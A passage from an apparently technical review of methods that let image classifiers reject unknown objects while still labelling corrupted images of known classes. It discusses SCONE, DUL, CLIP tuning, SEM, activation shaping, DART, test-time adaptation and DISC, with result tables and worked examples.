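SCONE's margin is clearly worth having for glass blur, but for defocus blur it lowered detection by 10 points with no benefit, because WOODS had not harmed performance there. These tests also don't show whether SCONE would help a car that has collected images in fog and then encounters snow.

On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, SCONE classified 65.3% of noisy images correctly, compared with 44.5% for WOODS. However, it also accepted more images of unknown plants as known classes, 27.1% compared with 10.5%. The comparison didn't include a standard network, so it can't show whether SCONE improved on ordinary training in both respects.

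### Two kinds of doubt

Zhang and colleagues argue that a network can be trained to reject unknown classes and still accept corrupted images of known ones. Outlier exposure trains a network to give unfamiliar objects more even class probabilities, but the network also uses those probabilities to choose a label. Their method, decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL), separates uncertainty about which class an image shows from uncertainty about whether the image resembles the training data.

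To do this, DUL turns the network's outputs into one positive number per class, α_k, which can be read as the amount of evidence for that class. Together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The probabilities that the classifier reports are its averages:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_j \alpha_j.$$

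Two networks outputs with the same proportions can rest on very different amounts of evidence:

| | α = (20, 1, 1) | α = (2, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 0.91, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.91, 0.045, 0.045 |
| Entropy of these probabilities | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Total evidence α₀ | 22 | 2.2 |
| Standard deviation of the first probability | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Both images get the label "car" and an MSP of 0.91, so no MSP threshold could separate them, but their total evidence differs by a factor of ten. If the first image were a car in snow and the second a tractor, a system could use total evidence to accept the car and reject the tractor without making the label "car" any less certain.

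Zhang and colleagues use total evidence as their measure on ImageNet-200. On CIFAR they use differential entropy, which measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is. The two can disagree when some α_k is below 1, because the distribution then concentrates in the corners, where one class has nearly all the probability. Differential entropy is −4.2 for the first column of the table and −15.2 for the second, so by that measure the tractor would be the more familiar image. The ImageNet-200 networks avoid this problem because their α_k are always at least 1.

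DUL starts from a trained classifier and fine-tunes it on labelled images and outliers. In the form that most of the experiments use, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[\lambda \max\big(0,\, h_0(\tilde{x}) + m - h(\tilde{x})\big) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}) \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)\Big].$$

Here h is the doubt about familiarity and p the class probabilities, while h₀ and p₀ are their values before fine-tuning. The middle term penalises the network until its doubt about an outlier has risen by m. The KL term measures how far the class probabilities have moved and penalises any change. Outlier exposure would even out the tractor's probabilities, whereas DUL is designed to preserve them. This also lets DUL avoid the dilemma theorem, which links harm on corrupted images to evenly spread probabilities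 on images of unknown classes.

### DUL's results

The table compares DUL with the standard network, using the energy score for the latter. The noise is Gaussian throughout.

| Known classes | Outliers | Accuracy, noisy: standard | Accuracy, noisy: DUL | FPR95: standard | FPR95: DUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | 87.4% | 88.0% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 87.4% | 87.9% | 32.5% | 6.9% |
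| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 56.0% | 56.3% | 67.4% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 56.0% | 56.2% | 67.4% | 23.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-800 | 74.8% | 75.6% | 51.9% | 49.1% |

DUL's results on CIFAR are the best evidence so far that a network can learn to reject unknown classes without losing accuracy on noisy images of known ones. The small gains in accuracy are within or close to the variation between training runs, so DUL preserves tolerance of noise but doesn't improve it. The results for all 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C support this. With ImageNet-RC as the outliers, DUL's average error was 23.7%, against 23.6% for the standard network. On glass blur, where outlier exposure had raised the error from 42% to 82%, DUL kept it at 43%.

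ImageNet-200 is a weaker test because DUL's acceptance rate for unknown images was only 3 points lower than the standard network's, and outlier exposure had barely reduced accuracy there.

A further experiment suggests which part of DUL does the work. Zhang and colleagues added the KL term to the two older losses on CIFAR-10, with ImageNet-RC as the outliers:

| Training | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95 |
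|---|---|---|
| Energy loss | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| Energy loss with KL term | 87.5% | 6.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Outlier exposure with KL term | 87.4% | 29.6% |

Without a Dirichlet distribution, the energy loss with the KL term performs almost as well as DUL, although it loses about 1 point of accuracy on clean images. Adding the KL term to outlier exposure removes most of its benefit, because the term penalizes the change in class probabilities that outlier exposure trains for. An energy score, by contrast, can fall while the class probabilities stay the same. The important requirement seems to be a score that can change independently of the label, and the Dirichlet distribution is one way to get it.

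A system also needs to accept the corrupted images it labels correctly. DUL rejects images based on its uncertainty about whether they are familiar, and that uncertainty also rises with noise. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with DUL, the average differential entropy rose from −21.2 on clean images to −17.0 with moderate noise and −14.6 with the strongest. Zhang and colleagues present high uncertainty on noisy images as the intended behaviour. But a threshold set on clean images would probably reject more images as noise increased, including many that were labelled correctly. DUL may therefore have replaced wrong labels with wrong rejections, which FPR95 and accuracy don't measure.

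### Why SCONE scored below the baseline

Zhang and colleagues also tested SCONE. With ImageNet-RC as the outliers, it labelled 78.8% of noisy CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 87.4% for the standard network. This seems to contradict the results of Bai and colleagues.

The set-ups explain most of the difference. Zhang and colleagues assumed that engineers have no corrupted images during fine-tuning, but SCONE's gain depends on those images. They also set the margin to 1. Taken literally, this lets clean images have energy above zero, which is looser than having no margin. If they meant −1, that value gained less than 3 points in the original sweep. Either way, they tested a version of SCONE that was close to WOODS, and the two methods had similar results. WOODS had 80.1% accuracy and an FPR95 of 7.1%, while SCONE had 78.8% and 7.0%.

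Accuracy may have fallen below the baseline, instead of merely failing to rise, because ImageNet-RC overlaps with the known classes. In the original experiment without noisy images, where the unknown images were house numbers, SCONE did not reduce accuracy. On ImageNet-200, where the outliers excluded the known classes, SCONE matched the standard network at 74.9%.

The comparison is therefore a poor test of SCONE as its designers intended it, but it does show the risk of using SCONE without corrupted images. SCONE needs a collection of images that includes both the corruption and the kind of unknown object it will meet later. DUL needs only outliers, which are easier to find. However, Zhang and colleagues used different weights and margins for different pairs of datasets, so DUL will probably need tuning.

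### Later methods

Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested SCONE on data that change over time, such as American school yearbook portraits spanning a century. Their method, *Temp-SCONE*, added a penalty when the network's confidence drifted from one period to the next. When the data changed gradually, the penalty improved accuracy on noisy images. Its effect on detection was mixed for a convolutional network and better for a vision transformer.

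When SCONE was moved from CIFAR-10 through three other datasets, its FPR95 rose sharply after the first move and its accuracy fell. The penalty proposed in the same study didn't help. The main version of this experiment changed several things at once. Imagenette, the second dataset, has different classes from CIFAR-10, and the unknown images changed from cropped scenes to house numbers, places and textures. In the original SCONE paper, places were already much harder for SCONE than cropped scenes. The result shows that SCONE needs retuning in a new setting, but it doesn't show which change caused the failure.

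Training can also use human labels. Naiknaware and colleagues report that AHA, a 2024 method from some of SCONE's designers, outperforms SCONE by having people label a few collected images from the region where corrupted and unknown ones are hardest to tell apart. This gives up SCONE's main convenience, that it needs no labels for collected images, but the labels could resolve the confusion that SCONE's margin handles indirectly.

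Other recent work trains for the correct-label criterion. *TrustLoRA* (2025) applies it to corrupted and unknown images and adapts a network by training a small set of added weights. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) introduces SURE+ and scores it on misclassified and unknown images together. SURE+ beat PixMix, AugMix, RegMixup and other training methods on CIFAR-100. It also did best on ImageNet with most confidence scores when the researchers fine-tuned DINOv3, a large vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled images, to 88.5% accuracy. These SURE+ results cover clean images and unknown classes, but not corrupted images of known classes, such as the car in snow.

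### Large pretrained models

A model already trained on sketches, snowy scenes and photos from bad cameras might need no special training. CLIP is the usual candidate. It compares an image's features with those of captions such as "a photo of a car" and uses the similarities as logits. Engineers can use it without further training ("zero-shot") or tune it on a few labelled images.

In *ΔEnergy*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) treated 40% of ImageNet's classes as known and the rest as unknown. Their shifted images of known classes were sketches, renditions, new photographs and photographs chosen for their difficulty, not images with added noise or blur. Using the softmax score, zero-shot CLIP separated known from unknown classes with an AUROC of 85.8% when the known images were clean, but only 75.7% when they were shifted. The paper's own score, which measures how much the energy changes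 when the best-matching caption's similarity is set to zero, reached 87.1% and 78.7%. CLIP therefore has this problem even before fine-tuning, despite being pretrained on a huge collection.

Tuning can make the trade-off worse. The researchers tuned CLIP on 16 images per class with several published methods, including two, CRoFT and GalLoP, that aim at both goals. GalLoP had the best accuracy on clean images (84.5%), but its AUROC for separating shifted known images from unknown ones was 57%, not far above chance. On two collections whose images vary in style or source, CRoFT raised accuracy on shifted images from 96.1% to 97.3% (PACS) and from 75.1% to 80.2% (VLCS), but it also doubled the average FPR95, from 27.2% to 56.5%.

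Lin Zhu and colleagues did better with their own tuning method, which keeps CLIP's weights fixed and learns only the wording of the caption, as a set of numbers. During tuning, they delete the parts of each image's features that match its caption least, and reward captions that still fit what remains. Accuracy on shifted images rose to 97.2% on PACS and 81.7% on VLCS, while the average FPR95 fell from 25.5% to 21.0% with the same score. On the ImageNet split, the AUROC for shifted images rose from 78.7% to 81.9%. Both aims improved modestly, but the FPR95 on ImageNet was still 66%, which is far too high for a system that must reject unknown objects.

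Forgetting is a likely reason tuning so often hurts. *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that tuned versions of CLIP got much worse at detection when the known images had unfamiliar styles or belonged to classes absent from the tuning set. For the absent classes, the models also relied less on the foreground object. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models tuned on a few examples are biased towards the image style of those examples.

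On one group of datasets in the same benchmark, zero-shot CLIP did better with shifted images of known classes than with unshifted ones. What counts as a shift for CLIP depends on its pretraining images, not on the engineer's starting dataset. Whether a class is unknown also depends on pretraining. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) points out that some detectors use the names of the unknown classes, so that only the images are new to them. Even without those names, CLIP's pretraining probably included many captioned photographs of an "unknown" class such as deer. A good result with CLIP may therefore show that it can tell listed classes from unlisted ones, which is easier than recognising that an object is new.

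## Can the score be corrected after training?

Engineers who use someone else's classifier may have neither its training images nor the budget to retrain it. Some methods change only the score. Others use the images that arrive while the system runs, either to move the boundary between known and unknown classes or to keep adjusting the network. These adaptive methods produce the largest improvements, but their results depend on which images arrive.

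### Subtracting the style

Yang and colleagues designed SEM, a score that is meant to ignore style. Suppose an image's features x combine content x_s, such as the shape of a car, with style x_n, such as snow. If content and style are independent, then

$$p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n).$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives a score for content alone:

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n).$$

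There is no reliable way to extract x_s, but the right-hand side doesn't require it. Yang and colleagues estimate p(x) by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the network's final features. For p(x_n), they use another Gaussian mixture, the style score that solved the classic digit test.

Some invented values show the intended effect:

| Image | log p(x) | log p(x_n) | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
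| Car, clean | −20 | −10 | −10 |
| Car in snow | −60 | −45 | −15 |
| Tractor, clean | −50 | −10 | −40 |

The snowy car has a lower log p(x) than the tractor, but most of its deficit comes from the snow. Subtracting the style term raises the car's score above the tractor's.

The independence assumption is doubtful because polar bears appear in snow more often than camels do. Without it, the subtraction leaves log p(x_s | x_n), which measures how common the content is in that style. This score could still be useful, but training photographs taken in sunshine give no information about which objects are common in snow.

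A second problem arises if the final features have already lost much of the style. Snow then hardly lowers log p(x), but the subtraction still adds a bonus for unusual style. The logarithm of a Gaussian density falls with the square of the distance from its centre, so an image with a very unusual style can get a very large bonus, whatever it shows.

In the full-spectrum tests, SEM had the best AUROC for near unknown classes on all three benchmarks:

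| Benchmark | Energy | Mahalanobis | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS | 31.6% | 69.8% | 88.5% |
| OBJECTS | 65.9% | 72.5% | 75.7% |
| Chest X-rays | 45.5% | 80.0% | 97.2% |

The gain was smallest on OBJECTS, the only one of the three that includes artificially corrupted images. SEM's FPR95 there was 87%, slightly worse than the energy score's 83%. SEM also accepted 99.7% of MNIST digits as CIFAR-10 objects at the usual threshold, as would be expected if it raised the scores of images in an unusual style too much.

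SEM also does worse when all the known images are clean. On the classic DIGITS test, its reported average for near unknown classes was 93.9%, against 99.5% for energy. The separate results for letters and clothes average 97.3% for SEM and 99.8% for energy, so the loss may be closer to 2.5 points than to 6. For textures, SEM reached only 77%, while energy was almost perfect.

Subtracting the style explains less of the gain on DIGITS than the derivation suggests. For near unknown classes, the density of the final features alone gave an AUROC of 87.3%, and the subtraction raised it only to 88.5%. It added 9 points for far unknown classes. SEM is also only partly a correction after training, because Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the network for ten epochs to make the style statistics of training images more alike and to push those of artificially blended images away. Without this fine-tuning,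 the AUROC for near unknown classes fell from 88.5% to 83.0%.

### Reshaping the features

Activation-shaping methods such as ASH are designed to improve the energy score by editing the features before it is computed. ASH-S, one version of ASH, removes many of the smaller features and multiplies the rest by e^r, where r is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of those that remain. If the features are (4, 3, 2, 1) and ASH-S removes the smaller two, r is 10/7 and the others are multiplied by about 4. If the features are (8, 1, 0.5, 0.5), r is 10/9 and the remaining two are multiplied by about 3.

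Scaling therefore favours images whose features are more evenly spread. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that the condition under which this should help held in only one of four standard test set-ups. The paper's method, RAS, keeps the order of the features but discards their sizes. It sorts the features of each training image, then averages the largest values across images, the second-largest values and so on. It replaces each feature of a new image with the average for its rank. If the average profile is (5, 2, 1), features of (1.5, 3, 0.2) become (2, 5, 1).

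If blur halves every feature, their order stays the same, so the energy score after RAS doesn't change. But RAS also strengthens the weak features of an unknown object, even when their weakness helped identify the object as unknown.

Both methods improve on the energy score in the full-spectrum tests, although neither removes the problem:

| AUROC, all unknown | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, full-spectrum | ImageNet-200, standard | ImageNet-200, full-spectrum |
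|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.0% | 66.7% | 87.5% | 59.0% |
| RAS | 86.6% | 70.3% | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| ASH-S | 89.7% | 76.3% | 90.5% | 67.2% |

On ImageNet, RAS lost 16 points and the energy score lost 17 when shifted images were added, so most of RAS's advantage over the energy score was already there on clean images. Real shifts evidently do more than shrink the features evenly. ASH-S lost less, 13 points, but on ImageNet-200 with the hardest set of unknown classes, ASH-S and RAS had full-spectrum AUROCs of 51% and 47%, no better than guessing.

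ASH-S also depends on the network design. In many recent networks the final features can be negative, which makes the ratio r meaningless. With a vision transformer, ASH-S had an AUROC of 23% even though all the known images were clean, while RAS reached 81%. ASH-S needs a sample of unknown images to choose how many features to remove, whereas RAS has no such setting.

### Following the stream

The scores above still compare an image of a snowy car with clean training images. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* proposes DART, which compares the image with others that arrive at about the same time. If snow shifts the features of cars and deer alike, the two classes may remain separable even though both have moved away from the training images.

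DART represents each group by a prototype, the average of its features. It needs no labels or training images and leaves the network unchanged:

1. For the first batch, it computes each image's MSP and finds the cut that best separates the scores into two groups. The high-scoring group gives the known prototype and the low-scoring group the unknown one.
2. In each later batch, it scores every image by its distances to the two prototypes:

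$$s(x) = \frac{d_{\text{unknown}}(x)}{d_{\text{known}}(x) + d_{\text{unknown}}(x)}.$$

3. It divides the batch into two groups by this score, discards images unusually far from their prototype, and averages the rest.
4. Each new prototype is 80% the old one and 20% the new average.

An image 3 units from the known prototype and 6 from the unknown one scores 6/(3 + 6), or 0.67. If snow moves every image by the same amount, the prototypes move by that amount too over several batches, and the score returns to 0.67.

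DART does this at several layers and averages the scores, because noise does more damage in late layers and blur in early ones. The "known" and "unknown" prototypes can also get swapped, so every tenth batch DART compares them with the average features of high-MSP images. If the "known" prototype is much farther from that average than the other, DART swaps them back.

The main test used a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet. All 15 corruptions, at the highest severity, affected images of both known and unknown classes. ODIN, the strongest fixed score, is a variant of MSP that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input image.

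| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 26.3% | 97.8% |
| MSP | 72.8% | 71.6% |
| Energy | 76.2% | 68.9% |
| ODIN | 80.0% | 59.3% |
| DART | 89.1% | 19.2% |

FPR95 is the share of unknown-class images a method accepts when it accepts 95% of known-class images. On corrupted images, it was 19% for DART and 59% for ODIN. The 5% of known-class images rejected are also errors if the system should accept all of them. But the evaluators set a new threshold for each batch using the true labels, which a system in use wouldn't have. DART also doesn't correct the classifier's labels, so some of the accepted images would be mislabelled.

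The advantage was smaller in other tests. On CIFAR-100, DART had an AUROC of 77.7%, compared with 83.6% for OODD, another method that learns from incoming images. On ImageNet-O, a collection of unknown objects chosen to be difficult, DART still accepted 69% of unknown images.

DART's most restrictive requirement is a steady supply of unknown objects. Half the images in each main test batch were unknown. In a test with wildlife photographs as the unknown class, AUROC was 96% with this mixture but 70% when only one image in ten was unknown. Starting with five balanced batches and updating the prototypes more slowly raised the 70% back to 96%, and kept AUROC at 89% when only one image in 100 was unknown. Engineers would need suitable unknown objects in advance to create those balanced batches, and it is unclear how they would get them. A car might also drive for hours without meeting a deer.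 DART would still divide every batch into two groups, and it could treat images of the cars most obscured by snow as unknown.

The corruption must also be similarly severe in both groups. AUROC stayed above 90% when the types of corruption differed, but it fell below 0.4%, an almost perfectly reversed ranking, when known images had the highest severity and unknown images a lower one. The check for swapped prototypes relies on MSP, which was probably higher for the clearer unknown images. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* describes such a difference in severity as unlikely within one scene. It could still occur in fog, which hides a distant car much more than a nearby deer. It also occurs in the invented example, where the car is covered in snow and the tractor is clear.

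### Adapting the network as it runs

Test-time adaptation changes the network itself, using unlabelled images as they arrive. TENT, a widely used method from 2021, adjusts the network to reduce the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. This is reasonable if every image shows a known class and most predicted labels are right, but any confident prediction for an unknown object is wrong.

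The gradient shows what happens. If H is the entropy of an image's predicted probabilities p, a step of size η that reduces H changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_c = \eta\, p_c\,(\log p_c + H).$$

The change is positive for classes with a probability above e^(−H). The top class is always one of these unless all the probabilities are equal. In the invented example, a step with η = 2 raises the snowy car's MSP from 0.69 to 0.85 and the tractor's from 0.93 to 0.96. With the threshold at 0.8, the system no longer rejects the snowy car, but rejecting the tractor would now take an even higher threshold. A real network shares its weights across images, so a step taken on a tractor can also change the predictions for cars.

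In *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026) compared such methods on streams of images corrupted at the highest severity. The streams mixed CIFAR-10 images with images of house numbers, which served as the unknown class.

| Adaptation | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 77.9% | 79.5% |
| Normalisation statistics only | 84.2% | 80.4% | 76.9% |
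| TENT | 79.1% | 67.8% | 95.8% |
| OSTTA | 84.2% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| ROSETTA | 84.9% | 85.1% | 66.0% |
| UniEnt | 84.3% | 92.2% | 37.3% |
| UAPA | 84.5% | 96.2% | 13.6% |

TENT reduced both accuracy and the ability to detect unknown objects. Recomputing only the averages and spreads in the network's normalisation layers, without minimising entropy, improved both, so adaptation is not harmful in itself.

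OSTTA comes from *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023), the first work on adaptation with unknown classes in the stream. It leaves out images for which the adapted network is less confident than the original network in the label the original predicted. Confidence tends to fall for unknown objects and mislabelled known ones because the many correctly labelled images have more influence on the shared weights. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, OSTTA avoided TENT's loss of accuracy, but its AUROC was still lower than with no adaptation. A likely reason, given in *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* (2025), is that minimising entropy only on selected images does little to widen the gap between known and unknown ones.

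UniEnt, from *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), widens the gap directly. It first estimates which images show known classes, then minimises an objective of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{likely known}}[H] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{likely unknown}}[H].$$

The minus sign makes predictions on suspected unknown objects less confident. This is similar to outlier exposure, except that the system selects the outliers itself and nobody checks them. If it mistakes snowy cars for unknown objects, it will train itself to make less confident predictions on snowy cars.

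Two 2026 methods try to reduce this conflict. ROSETTA, from *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, uses separate losses for classifying corrupted known images and detecting unknown ones. UAPA, by Hu and colleagues, sorts the images by combining two signs of an unknown class. One is low similarity between the image's features and the classifier's class weights, measured in an unchanged copy of the network. The other is low total evidence, which DUL also uses. UAPA then raises or lowers entropy accordingly, and moves the features of suspected unknown objects away from known-class prototypes.

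Hu and colleagues also report the area under the OSCR curve. Dividing this area by accuracy gives the chance that a correctly labelled corrupted image scores higher than an image of an unknown object. That chance is about 84% without adaptation, 74% with TENT and 97% with UAPA. On this test, UAPA greatly reduced the conflict between accepting correctly labelled corrupted images and rejecting unknown objects.

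But house numbers are easy to distinguish from animals and vehicles. On corrupted Tiny ImageNet images, with corrupted ImageNet-O photographs as the unknown classes, UAPA raised a ResNet-50's AUROC from 48% to 67% but still accepted 81% of unknown images at the usual threshold. With a vision transformer, UAPA's AUROC was only 53%. TENT improved the ResNet-50's AUROC from 48% to 52%, so minimising entropy doesn't always make detection worse.

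UAPA's sorting also depends on the batch, because it rescales uncertainty so that the most uncertain image in each batch gets a value of about 1, even if every image shows a known class. In a stream with few unknown objects, this could increase the risk of training the network to be less confident about corrupted images of known classes.

### Identifying the kind of shift

A system could respond better if it knew why an image was unusual. It might remove the noise from a corrupted photograph and classify it again, or send it to a person, but refuse to label an unknown object. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that a single score isn't enough to make these choices, and proves that different distributions of images can produce identical distributions of scores. In the invented example, a tram could have the same MSP as the snowy car.

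The theorem shows that some distributions are indistinguishable, but it doesn't show that corrupted cars and new vehicles are among them. The proof also works for a list of scores, as long as different images can share the same list. Adding more scores to the list may help in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish that it will.

The paper's method, DISC, uses a diffusion model (an image generator that learns to remove noise) trained on known images. For each new image, DISC adds noise at several levels, uses the model to remove it, and compares the noisy and cleaned versions. It compares their pixels, local structure, texture, fine detail and the features of other networks. Each measure gives one number at each noise level, and a small classifier learns from labelled examples to identify the kind of shift from these numbers.

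The ImageNet test included corrupted images, hard-to-classify photographs of known classes, unknown objects from ImageNet-O, CIFAR-10 images and handwritten digits. With labelled examples, DISC identified the source of 62% of images, compared with 34% for a classifier that combined the scores of ten standard detectors. Without labelled examples, grouping similar lists gave 48% for DISC and 23% for the combined scores. On CIFAR-10, DISC's advantage with labelled examples was only half a percentage point (71.3% against 70.8%), so combining scores that take little compute may be enough in some settings.

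These percentages measure how well DISC recognises which dataset an image comes from, but a system has to decide whether to accept or reject the image. Confusing digits with CIFAR-10 images would do no harm if the system should reject both, whereas confusing a corrupted car with a vehicle from an unknown class would matter a great deal. Digits and enlarged CIFAR-10 images are also easy to recognise by their style. None of the test groups combined both shifts, as an image of a deer in snow does.

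The labelled examples are another obstacle, because engineers must anticipate the kinds of shift the system will meet. DISC must also run the diffusion model at many noise levels for every image, which could be too slow for a moving car but acceptable for a hospital archive. Mistakes could cause harm in either setting. If the system mistook a snowy deer for a corrupted image of a car and removed the snow, the classifier might label the clearer picture "car" with even more confidence.
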